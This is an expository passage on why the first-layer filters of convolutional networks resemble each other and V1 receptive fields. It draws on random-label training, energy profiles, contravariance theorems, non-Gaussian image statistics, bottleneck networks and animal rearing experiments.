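Researchers can change an artificial network's objective while keeping the images the same. The most drastic change is to give every training photograph a random label, so that knowing what a cat looks like no longer helps the network predict the label. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard networks can still fit such labels perfectly, though only by memorizing the photographs. If these networks still learn the same first layer as networks trained on correct labels, the need to recognize objects can't be what shapes it.

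### The energy profile of a first layer

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, compared networks by the mixture of spatial frequencies in their first layers. They computed the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the image patches that the filters cover. In natural images these run roughly from coarse patterns to fine ones. For K filters w₁, …, w_K, the energy in component i is given by

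eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the filters. The list e₁, e₂, … is the energy profile, which records how sensitive the layer as a whole is to each component. An untrained layer has a nearly flat profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and falls off on both sides.

Chowers and Weiss measured how similar two layers were by correlating their profiles. Most of their networks were versions of VGG11, an image classifier whose first-layer filters cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so each profile has 27 entries. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

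| Networks compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

On all three image sets, randomizing the labels changed the profile less than replacing VGG11 with ResNet18 did. The bottom row is less informative than it looks, because the small random variations in a flat profile wouldn't correlate with much anyway.

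Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. The deeper the VGG network, the less difference this made, and in deep versions the loss and accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. The later layers can evidently compensate for a poor first layer, so a search method that selected only for low training loss, such as a genetic algorithm, need not find the same energy profile every time. Chowers and Weiss conclude that the consistent profile comes from the images together with a bias of gradient descent.

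Small filters probably make this experiment look more decisive than it is. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours contains only 27 numbers, and 64 random filters preserve all of them, at least before the nonlinearity. AlexNet's first layer has far fewer filters than its patches have numbers, so freezing it might reduce performance more. The conclusion is also difficult to extend to V1, because natural selection responds to performance. It would apply there only if learning or development in the cortex has a bias similar to that of gradient descent.

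### Learning from chance correlations

To find the source of this bias, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler, linear network. It applies K filters, averages each filter's responses over the whole image, and adds the averages to predict the label. Gradient descent with learning rate η reduces the squared error.

Consider one principal component, and let λᵢ be its standard deviation across patches. Each step of gradient descent shrinks the distance between the average filter and its best value along this component by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ². If the filter starts near zero, its weight on the component after t steps is about

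(bᵢ/λᵢ²) · [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ]

where bᵢ is the average product of the component and the label over the training set. With random labels and unlimited data, bᵢ would be zero. In a finite training set some correlation remains by chance, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ, because a component that varies more gives larger products. Putting λᵢ in place of bᵢ gives the energy profile, up to a constant:

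eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

Labels don't appear in this formula, so it should also apply to true labels, provided that they too are uncorrelated with the individual components. Chowers and Weiss measured these correlations for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes and found them close to zero. This is plausible, since it's hard to tell a dog from a truck by how bright or striped one tiny patch is.

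Take a learning rate of η = 0.1 and three components with λ = 2, 1 and 0.1. The formula gives these energies:

| Training steps | λ = 2 (coarse) | λ = 1 (middle) | λ = 0.1 (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The layer is most sensitive to the coarse component at first because that component has the most variance. By step 10, sensitivity to the coarse component has almost stopped growing and the middle component has overtaken it, which reproduces the peak at intermediate frequencies. The fine component overtakes both if training continues for long enough. In the limit, the layer's sensitivity to each component is inversely proportional to the component's standard deviation, so all three contribute equally to the output (2 × 0.5 = 1 × 1 = 0.1 × 10). This is whitening, and it emerges even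 though no term in the objective rewards it. In the linear model, the peak at intermediate frequencies is therefore a temporary stage on the way to the training fixed point.

Chowers and Weiss argue in their proof that with enough patches, each chance correlation will be close to its expected size. But the scatter around that size stays at about 76% of it, however large the training set is. The formula therefore describes an average over many random labellings, and a single run of the linear network could differ considerably from it. The proof also assumes that patches in the same image are uncorrelated, which is false for overlapping patches.

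Real networks still follow the formula well. Its correlation with measured profiles averaged 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, against 0.1 for untrained layers. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t to fit each profile, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive, but they derived everything else from the patch variances.

They also tested the predicted whitening without fitting anything. Pixels 10 apart in the original images had a correlation above 0.5, and random filters left this almost unchanged. Learned filters reduced it to around 0.2, so the whitening was substantial but incomplete.

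Finally, they altered the training data. When they amplified one principal component in every patch, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted from the new variance. When they instead sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten classes by their energy in one component, the labels correlated with the patches, and the task began to affect the profile. For the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles learned from these labels and from random labels dropped to around zero. So the images determine the profile only because ordinary labels correlate so weakly with individual patches.

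An exact equation shows how both influences can enter. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, considered training with weight decay, a penalty of strength α on large weights. At a training fixed point, the weight matrix W of a layer satisfies

WᵀW = −(1/nα) Σ gⱼxⱼᵀ

where n is the number of training examples, xⱼ is the layer's input for example j, and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. In the first layer, the images supply the inputs and the task helps to determine the gradients. The left-hand side contains the energy profile, since eᵢ² = uᵢᵀWᵀWuᵢ/K. But the gradients also depend on the trained network, so one can't use the equation to calculate the profile from the images and labels alone. It leaves open how much the task matters in a particular case, which is what the random-label experiments measure.

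### A symmetry argument for nonlinear networks

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already proved a related result without assuming a linear network. If the inputs are Gaussian with zero mean, the labels are random, and the starting weights favour no direction, then the covariance matrix of the trained first-layer weights has the same principal components as that of the data. This holds for any architecture of the later layers, any learning rate and any number of classes.

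The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the sign of one principal component in every input doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian inputs or of starting weights, and random labels are independent of the inputs. The distribution of trained weights must therefore also stay the same. But the reversal changes the sign of the covariance between the weights on this component and the weights on any other. That covariance must then equal its own negative, which means it is zero and the weights on different components are uncorrelated.

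In principle, the argument fails for real labels, because reversing a component could turn a picture of a cat into something else. Maennel and colleagues still found the alignment with real labels on CIFAR-10. They give the same explanation as Chowers and Weiss, that small patches are nearly independent of the label.

Their theorem doesn't determine how much weight each component receives. In their experiments, the weight first rose with the component's standard deviation and then fell, with both random and real labels. They suggest that components with more variance learn faster, but that training limits the weight of the largest ones because they would otherwise dominate the rest. The formula for linear networks gives a curve of the same shape after a finite number of steps, as in the row for step 10 above.

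In another experiment, Maennel and colleagues first trained a small network on random labels, which sped up later training on real ones. They then replaced the trained first-layer filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and kept almost all of the speed-up. These random filters have the right mixture of frequencies, but their phases aren't aligned to form edges. At least for speeding up training, then, the filters' second-order statistics were enough, and their individual shapes hardly mattered.

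### The same profile from different filters

The energy profile doesn't determine those shapes either. For example, the filters (0.527, 0.527) and (1.581, −1.581) whiten two pixels with a correlation of 0.8, and so do (1.491, −0.745) and (−0.745, 1.491). Each filter in the first pair responds to only one principal component, while each filter in the second responds to both. But the average squared response to each component is the same for both pairs, so both have e₁ = 0.527 and e₂ = 1.581.

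Rotating any set of filters among themselves replaces W by RW, where RᵀR = I, and leaves WᵀW unchanged. The energy profile depends on the filters only through WᵀW, so a layer of clean Gabor functions and a layer of shapeless mixtures of them can have identical profiles. A correlation of 0.99 between two profiles therefore doesn't show that the layers have the same filters. Pairwise correlations leave the same ambiguity in efficient coding, where they determine the filters only up to a rotation.

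A more basic limitation of the linear theory is that it can't produce filters with many orientations and positions, like those in V1 and AlexNet. In this theory every filter receives exactly the same update at every step, so filters that start near zero end up nearly identical. One filter with the right mixture of frequencies is enough to decorrelate responses at different places in the image.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. Their method finds weighted sums of the responses in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in another. By this measure, early layers were equally similar across networks whether the labels were true or random, and true labels made the networks more alike only in later layers.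 Because the method compares weighted sums, it too can't show whether individual filters match. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, summarize their comparison as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". This need not contradict the shared energy profiles, since networks can memorize differently in later layers and still have similar first layers.

### Hard tasks may leave few solutions

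A quite different argument is that the task does determine individual filters. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call it the contravariance principle. The harder the task, the fewer networks can perform it, and the more similar any two of them are likely to be. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand classes. A brain that recognizes objects must meet demands similar to those of sorting photographs. Cao and Yamins compare the result to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages developed similarly shaped fins for swimming.

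They regard V1 as the front end of a system for recognizing objects, and point out that networks trained for object recognition predict V1 responses better than a bank of Gabor filters or a sparse code. This supports their view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the networks also differ from the simpler models in architecture. The definition of difficulty guarantees only that the harder task has no more solutions than the easier one, and even a small set can contain very different solutions.

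*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the principle into theorems. It compares two networks, A and B, by their pre-activations, the weighted sums that units compute before applying a nonlinearity. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a one-to-one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts A's pre-activations into B's for every input. This map can include a rotation, which mixes units together. The networks are strongly aligned if the map only reorders and rescales the units, so that each unit in A has its own counterpart in B.

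Surprisingly, weak alignment at two successive layers can force strong alignment at the earlier one. Suppose A has two units with pre-activations z₁ and z₂, and B's units compute (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. B is a rotated version of A, so the two are weakly aligned. Both networks then apply the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A's outputs bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, whereas B's bend along the diagonals z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂. The next layer forms weighted sums of these outputs. An affine map can stretch or combine such functions, but it can't move a bend. The networks therefore can't also be weakly aligned at the next layer unless their units match individually.

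This argument applies only to units that the network uses. For a ReLU unit, this means that some inputs fall on each side of its bend and that the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m(ε), the smallest number of used units in the layer with which a network of the given architecture can reach a loss of at most ε. If A has d units in the layer and reaches that loss, then

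AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d

where AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units that have an exact counterpart in B. For example, if a layer has 64 units and the task requires at least 48 of them, at least 75% must match. If 16 would be enough, the guarantee falls to 25%. A harder task raises m(ε) and with it the guaranteed agreement.

The bound assumes weak alignment at both layers, which also needs an explanation. Yamins and Nayebi explain it with their zippering theorems, which start from two networks whose final layers are weakly aligned and work backwards. If each layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates what others already compute, then strong alignment spreads upstream one layer at a time. The exceptions form a set of measure zero in the space of possible weights, like a line in a plane.

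Real networks never agree exactly, so there is also an approximate version. For a layer r upstream of the final layer s,

AxisAlign ≥ 1 − e² · ΠL² / [(1 − θ)²d]

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, θ is the accuracy required for two units to count as matched, and d is the number of units in layer r. Each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step upstream, and ΠL² is the product of their squares over all the steps. If e = 0.1, θ = 0.8, d = 64 and L = 2 at every step, at least 75% of the units must match three steps upstream, but the bound falls to zero at four steps. Whether the bound is useful for the first layer of a deep network depends on the actual values of L, which Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated.

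Yamins and Nayebi didn't run new experiments, but they list several that the theory needs. Pruning units or retraining narrower layers could give estimates of m(ε), and they expect m(ε)/d to be moderate or high in many cases. It is also unknown how close real networks and brains are to being minimal. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly from all possibilities, so in principle it could favour the exceptional cases, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should.

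The name "zippering" comes from an experiment by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They trained networks similar to AlexNet from different random starting weights and tried to predict one network's responses from another's. A linear map predicted the responses almost perfectly before each nonlinearity. The predictions were clearly worse after the nonlinearity, especially in the intermediate layers, but improved again at the next layer's pre-activations.

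Yamins and Nayebi cite this pattern in support of their theory, but it also shows that the match between units was incomplete. Thobani and colleagues used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. If every unit had an exact counterpart, applying softplus to both would preserve the match, and there would be no drop. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the pattern to mean that the networks share some units and differ in others, whose contribution the next layer suppresses. When Thobani and colleagues matched units individually, they predicted responses less well than with a linear map. Their networks were weakly aligned to a good approximation, but strongly aligned only in part at best.

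### Do the two results conflict?

Chowers and Weiss found that the task hardly affects the first layer, whereas Yamins and Nayebi argue that a hard task determines the filter each unit learns. The first claim is about the energy profile, which is the same for every rotation of the filters, and the second is about strong alignment, which depends on the rotation the network uses. Patch variances and gradient descent could determine the mixture of frequencies, while the task and the nonlinearity determine how the network divides that mixture among its units.

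A network that learns true labels and one that memorizes random labels are solving different tasks, so the theorems don't predict that their units will match, and the random-label results don't refute them either. For the same reason, contravariance can't explain why the two networks' energy profiles agree so closely. That agreement has to be explained by the images and the learning rule.

The frozen first layers are harder to reconcile with contravariance. Two deep VGG networks with different random first layers are automatically weakly aligned at that layer. Each layer's 64 random filters preserve all 27 numbers in a patch, so a linear map can convert one network's first-layer pre-activations into the other's. But their individual filters don't match, so the first theorem implies that the second layers can't be exactly weakly aligned, provided the first-layer units are used. Yet both networks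 classify about as well as fully trained ones.

The frozen networks don't contradict the theorems, which require more than equal performance. Two networks can have the same average loss and still give different outputs for many images. If they do, their final layers aren't exactly aligned and the zippering never starts. But Yamins and Nayebi also suggest that, for hard tasks, good performance alone forces individual units to align. The frozen networks are evidence against that claim, at least for 3-by-3 filters and a task as hard as CIFAR-10. On a harder task, networks with a random first layer might not match fully trained ones.

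A more direct test would be to train networks with larger filters, such as AlexNet's, on true and on random labels and compare individual filters. If random labels also produced Gabor-like filters, the images and the learning process would be enough to explain them. If random labels instead produced the right frequencies in shapeless combinations, the task would have to explain the rotation. Maennel and colleagues showed some 5-by-5 filters from networks trained on random labels. The alignment with the data was not obvious in single filters, but filters of that size have little room for stripes.

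Even perfect strong alignment wouldn't explain why the shared filters are Gabor-like, because two networks that shared any other set of filters would also satisfy the theorems, as long as their units matched. Deriving the filters' shape requires the higher-order statistics of the images, which neither the energy formula nor the contravariance theorems contain.

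## What happens when the images, the architecture or early visual experience is changed?

If higher-order statistics determine the shape of the filters, the filters should lose that shape when those statistics are removed from the images and nothing else is changed. This is difficult to do with photographs, but Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, did it with artificial images in which a single number controls how far the statistics depart from a Gaussian.

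### Images with the same correlations but no edges

Each of their images starts as a Gaussian random pattern z, which looks like blurry patches of light and dark. Every pixel then passes through a function ψ that levels off at both ends:

x = ψ(g·z) / Z(g)

where Z(g) keeps the variance of the pixels at 1. If the gain g is small, ψ is nearly a straight line over the relevant range and the image stays close to Gaussian. If g is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, so the patches get sharp edges.

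Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network to tell images with short-range correlations from images whose correlations extended twice as far. Each of its 100 hidden units received all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, so the design didn't restrict any unit to a small area. After training, the network classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of the units had large weights only in one small part of the image, while the weights of the others formed wave patterns across the whole image.

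To measure how localized a unit is, they used the inverse participation ratio of its weights:

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

This equals 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and 1/784, or about 0.001, if all the weights have the same size. A sinusoidal wave across the whole image gives a value of about 0.002.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt kept the network, task and training procedure the same but replaced the images in each class with Gaussian images that had exactly the same covariance. Accuracy was only slightly lower, so pairwise correlations were enough to solve the task. But every unit now learned waves instead of local filters, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training.

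A simplified model with one unit shows why. Leaving out the sums over the two classes, its weights change during training according to

dw/dt = a·Cw + b·ΔT(w, w, w)

where C is the covariance matrix and ΔT contains the part of the fourth-order statistics that the covariance can't account for. For Gaussian images ΔT is zero, which leaves only the first term. The eigenvectors of C are waves, so this term can only strengthen some waves relative to others. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second term from the equation, the localized weights vanished at every gain they tried.

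Learning in a smaller network also proceeded in stages. At first, the error fell in the same way for the sharp-edged images and the Gaussian ones. The two error curves separated at about the time the weights began to localize. Training is therefore shaped by second-order statistics early on and by higher-order statistics later.

Ingrosso and Goldt also trained a convolutional network on the same task. Its filters closely resembled the localized weights of the fully connected network, whether they were 9 or 59 pixels wide. On these images, then, the networks learned similar filters whether locality came from the architecture or the data. However, fully connected networks trained to classify photographs don't develop local filters without special techniques. AlexNet has locality built in, and so, largely, does V1 through its wiring, so the locality of their filters may owe more to these shared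 constraints than to the images.

### Which departures from a Gaussian matter

There are many ways of being non-Gaussian, and Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which of them lead to local filters. They analysed a single ReLU unit on the same kind of task. Early in training, the weight on pixel i changes in proportion to

φ(aᵢ) − [(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w]ᵢ

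Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the unit's weighted sum in the class with longer correlations. The second term depends only on covariances and mainly limits the size of the weights. The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, depends on how the brightness of single pixels is distributed.

For Gaussian pixels, φ is linear, φ(a) = 0.798a, so no part of the image gains an advantage. For pixels that are always +1 or −1, φ curves upwards. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.162, 1% more than the linear value, but a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.818, 28% more. Pixels that are already strongly correlated with the unit therefore gain disproportionate weight, and the weights concentrate in one place.

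To a first approximation, the curve bends upwards when the pixels have negative kurtosis and downwards when they have positive kurtosis. Kurtosis is lowest, at −2, when pixels take two opposite values equally often. In simulations with two families of images, the IPR was close to 1 when the kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. The IPR hardly varied across 30 random sets of starting weights, but the starting weights affect where the local filter forms. In 26 of 28 runs on data from an Ising chain, the equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak from the starting weights.

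High kurtosis, however, is not enough for the unit to learn local filters. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the covariances, the unit learns plain waves from elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, even when the unit's weighted sum has infinite kurtosis. Eichhorn and colleagues' direction-free model of image patches is an elliptical distribution, so if photographs followed it exactly, this kind of learning would not produce local filters from them.

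The theory conflicts with efficient coding on one point. ICA learned local filters from images whose pixels had a kurtosis of 7.66, but the single unit fails to learn local filters from inputs with this kind of distribution. ICA succeeds because it is sensitive to any departure from a Gaussian, regardless of sign. Two learners with the same input can therefore learn different filters, so shared statistics guarantee convergence only for learners sensitive to the same statistics. Lufkin and colleagues didn't test photographs. Their filters also have no preferred orientation, so the theory accounts for only one of the properties that make a filter Gabor-like.

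### One photograph instead of a million

The most extreme change to a training set of real photographs is to use only one. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) trained AlexNet on a single picture and about 1.3 million altered versions of it, made by cropping, rescaling, rotating, flipping and recolouring. They used three training methods that need no labels. RotNet learns to tell how far a picture is rotated, DeepCluster learns to predict groups it forms from its own features, and BiGAN learns to generate images and to reverse the process.

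The 96 first-layer filters were Gabor-like edge detectors and blobs of colour, closely resembling those of a network trained on ImageNet with labels. Asano and colleagues tested how useful each layer was by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output.

| Training | Source images | Accuracy from layer 1 | Accuracy from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
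| Labels | 1,281,167 | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| RotNet | 1,281,167 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| DeepCluster | 1,281,167 | 18.0% | 30.6% |
| DeepCluster | 1 | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| BiGAN | 1,281,167 | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| BiGAN | 1 | 20.4% | 16.0% |

For the first layer, one photograph was as good as the whole of ImageNet. For the fifth it was far worse.

This is less surprising given the photograph's size. At 2,560 by 1,920, it had nearly twice as many pixels as all ten of the pictures that Olshausen and Field used for sparse coding combined. A first-layer filter covers only 11 by 11 pixels at a time, and one busy street scene contains an enormous number of different patches of that size. A much smaller drawing worked nearly as well in some cases, but with RotNet and DeepCluster it gave less crisp filters and lower accuracy.

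The alterations also matter. When a smaller network was trained on unaltered copies of the drawing, its first-layer accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.9%, about the same as with random weights (57.8%). Rotation raised it to 61.4% and rescaling to 67.9%, slightly above the 66.5% the network reached with real images and labels. Rescaling shows the filters the same edges at many sizes, so Asano and colleagues were partly adding knowledge of natural images by hand.

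As discussed earlier, deep VGG networks did just as well with a frozen random first layer. Asano and colleagues froze the first two layers of AlexNet and trained the rest on ImageNet with labels. Random layers lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 42.6%, whereas layers learned from the single photograph with DeepCluster reached 52.5%. Good early features therefore do improve accuracy on a harder task with larger filters, which removes one reason to doubt that selection for performance could favor them in a network or an animal.

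### Noise instead of photographs

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on artificial images, teaching them to recognize two crops of the same image as related. They then tested the learned features on real objects. Some of the training images were noise with the frequencies, colours and sparseness of natural scenes. Others were "dead leaves" images, made by placing simple shapes at random until they cover the canvas. These contain many edges where one shape hides another.

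Using features from a ResNet50 trained on the best single type of noise, a linear classifier sorted photographs into 100 classes with 58.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 10.8% with an untrained network and 86.1% with one trained on ImageNet. As long as the noise had roughly the right balance of frequencies, matching that of natural images more closely helped only weakly.

One of the dead-leaves sets contained only squares with horizontal and vertical sides. Baradad and colleagues trained a network on these squares, with the same architecture and training method as for the other images, and visualized the patterns that most activate units in the third and fifth layers. The units responded only to horizontal and vertical structure. The shared-statistics explanation predicts this when certain orientations are missing from the input, although the same comparison for individual first-layer filters would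 be better evidence.

A follow-up paper, *Shaping Useful Noise* (Choi, Torralba and colleagues, 2026), tested which artificial images make good training data. It used a model of real photographs to estimate each image's probability, and compared the spread of these probabilities in each artificial set with the spread in ImageNet. The mismatch ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 0.5. Gaussian noise scored 0.5, and a vision transformer trained on it reached 20.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The closest match, a set of images from a diffusion model, scored 0.088 and gave 29.2%. Across the nine sets compared, the rank correlation between mismatch and accuracy was −0.87.

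Choi and colleagues found that a set of artificial images can be too uniform even if the images are probable, because real photographs range from plain, highly probable scenes to dense textures that are much less probable. But they measured the usefulness of whole networks, which is indirect evidence about early filters, because an image set could improve the deeper layers without changing the first.

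### A bottleneck changes where the oriented filters form

Oriented filters appear in the first layer of an ordinary convolutional network, but in a monkey they appear only in the cortex. Receptive fields are round earlier, in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, suspected that this difference arises because the optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the cortex has neurons.

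Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The first two layers represented the retina and the later ones the brain. In the control network, every convolutional layer had 32 channels, meaning 32 units at each position in the image. Most receptive fields in its second layer were oriented. The researchers then cut the second layer to four, two or one channels, keeping the images and task the same. The second layer's receptive fields became round, with a centre and an opposing surround, and oriented fields appeared in the third layer.

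They measured the change by dividing each unit's response to a bar at its best angle by its response to a perpendicular bar. With a single channel, this ratio averaged 1.56 in the second layer and 3.05 in the third. Random-noise filters had a ratio of 1.97, so the second-layer fields were rounder than those of random filters. When they added another narrow layer to represent the LGN, both narrow layers had round fields and the next layer had oriented ones.

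Lindsey and colleagues also let every unit in the narrow layer learn its own filter instead of sharing filters across the image. The receptive fields were still round, so the cause is the small number of units, not the small number of filter types. This is probably because a single oriented filter would lose information about edges at other angles, while a round one treats all angles alike and can still reduce the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The third layer again has many filters, and its oriented units combine rows of round fields, much as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for the cortex.

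Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) ran a related experiment in *LGN-CNN*, using a single 7-by-7 filter as the narrow layer in front of a network that classified photographs. After training, the filter had a 95% correlation with a standard mathematical model of a round LGN field. They had rotated the training images at random, but the correlation was still 94% without rotation, so the filter's round symmetry didn't depend on it.

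The extra filter also changed the layer after it. The average correlation between that layer's filters and their best Gabor fits rose from 72% in an ordinary network to 94%, and their shapes, plotted like those of Ringach's macaque cells, moved closer to the monkey data. The rise probably overstates the change, because Bertoni and colleagues fitted the combined effect of both layers in the new network, and passing a ragged 11-by-11 filter through a smooth round one would smooth it somewhat anyway.

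Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, repeated the experiment with a deeper network and CIFAR-10 images. Without the extra layer, the first layer contained a mixture of blobs and oriented filters. Adding the layer removed the blobs, and the filters in the next layer were sharply tuned to orientation. A few of these filters had more complicated shapes, and Bertoni and colleagues further analyzed only the 48 of 64 that looked most like Gabor functions.

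These experiments show that shared images are not enough to produce similar features, since the same photographs and task lead to round or oriented filters depending on how many units a layer has. On the shared-statistics explanation, the number of units is a constraint, and V1 resembles the first layer of AlexNet because both have plenty of units to spread the information over. On the fixed-point explanation, the width of the narrow layer would have to be a relevant perturbation. The depth of the network after that layer would be an irrelevant one, since changing it made no qualitative difference in Lindsey and colleagues' experiments as long as there was at least one further convolutional layer.

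### Kittens reared with stripes

In *Development of the Brain Depends on the Visual Environment*, Blakemore and Cooper (1970) kept kittens in the dark from two weeks to five months of age, except for about five hours a day inside a tall cylinder painted with either horizontal or vertical stripes. A wide collar kept each kitten from seeing its own body. Blakemore and Cooper later recorded from about 125 cortical neurons in two of the cats. None of the neurons had a preferred orientation within 20 degrees of the one that cat had never seen, and only 12 were within 45 degrees of it.

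Stryker and Sherk (1975), in *Modification of Cortical Orientation Selectivity in the Cat by Restricted Visual Experience*, could not reproduce this result, which at face value is the animal version of training a network on upright squares. They sampled neurons at regular intervals, without knowing how each cat had been raised. With these precautions, they found no clear bias in cats raised in striped cylinders, but they did find one in cats that had worn goggles with stripes inside. Goggles control the image better because a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head, which turns a vertical stripe into a slanted one on its retina.

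Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999), in *Influence of Experience on Orientation Maps in Cat Visual Cortex*, avoided the sampling problem by imaging a whole region of cortex at once. Kittens reared seeing stripes of a single orientation still had neurons for every orientation, but the one they had seen took up to twice the area of the one at right angles to it. Sengpiel and colleagues concluded that some neurons had shifted their preference towards the stripes. The other neurons probably hadn't just stopped responding, because the area for the familiar orientation had grown.

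So early experience changes the filters in the direction that the shared-statistics explanation predicts, but by much less than it would for a learner that starts from nothing. The cats still had horizontal filters, which we wouldn't expect a sparse-coding algorithm to learn from vertical stripes alone.

### Tuning before sight

Much of orientation tuning in cats and monkeys is innate, meaning that it develops without visual experience. In 1963 Hubel and Wiesel reported orientation-tuned neurons in very young kittens that had never had patterned vision. In *Ordered Arrangement of Orientation Columns in Monkeys Lacking Visual Experience* (1974), they reported tuned neurons, neatly arranged by orientation, in infant monkeys whose eyelids they had closed.

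Orientation tuning still needs normal vision to mature fully. White, Coppola and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *The Contribution of Sensory Experience to the Maturation of Orientation Selectivity in Ferret Visual Cortex*, reared ferrets in the dark and found that tuning developed but remained weaker than normal. Tuning was even weaker in ferrets that saw only blurred light through closed eyelids, so abnormal visual input can impair it more than no input.

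This is a problem for the analogy between a cortex and a network in training, because a network learns its filters from images and a newborn monkey has not yet seen any. The most direct reply is that the monkey's wiring adapted to natural scenes through evolution, as ancestors whose wiring was better suited to those scenes had more offspring over millions of years. That would still count as convergence through shared statistics, and it fits the comparison with convergent evolution better than individual learning does.

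But this reply removes the most direct test of the explanation, because no one can repeat primate evolution in a world without edges. It also makes the explanation depend more on the filters being useful, because selection can favour only what affects survival. The tiny reduction in redundancy that Eichhorn and colleagues measured therefore becomes a bigger problem.

Tuning can also be "innate" without genes specifying each connection. In *Development of Orientation Selectivity in Ferret Visual Cortex and Effects of Deprivation*, Chapman and Stryker (1993) found some neurons tuned to orientation in ferrets about a week before the eyes open. When they silenced the cortex with a drug, the tuning stopped maturing. Neurons are active before birth and before eye-opening, and the tuning seems to depend on this activity.

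### Visual input to the auditory cortex

If orientation tuning depended on developmental instructions found only in V1, no other part of the cortex should develop it. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested this in *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* by destroying the normal input to the auditory relay station in the thalamus of newborn ferrets. Fibres from the retina grew into the relay station instead, and it passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

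In the adult animals, neurons in the auditory cortex responded to light and were tuned to orientation about as sharply as those in V1, though their arrangement was less orderly. The main change to this tissue was the source of its input. This makes a blueprint specific to V1 unlikely and suggests that much of the cortex can produce oriented filters when it receives suitable signals.

We can't tell from the experiment which signals were responsible, because the rerouted fibres carried spontaneous activity from the retina in the first weeks and images afterwards. The two areas also have similar layers, cell types and rules for strengthening connections, so the experiment compares two closely related learners, much like a comparison of two convolutional networks.

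### Can spontaneous activity train the same code?

Before the eyes open, waves of activity sweep across the retina, and the LGN and cortex also generate spontaneous activity. In *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) proposed that the cortex learns from this activity, using the same efficient-coding strategy that it later applies to natural scenes. They call this innate learning, and they used a simplified model of the activity to show how a visual system could have an efficient code before it sees anything.

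This largely removes the conflict between innate tuning and learning from statistics. Genes would only have to specify a process that generates suitable patterns, which is much simpler than specifying every neuron's connections. Experience could then refine the result, which fits the finding that kittens reared with stripes still had cortical responses to orientations they had not seen, but over a smaller area. Baradad and colleagues also mention retinal waves as a biological parallel to training on noise, and their networks learned a good deal about real images from a simple random process.

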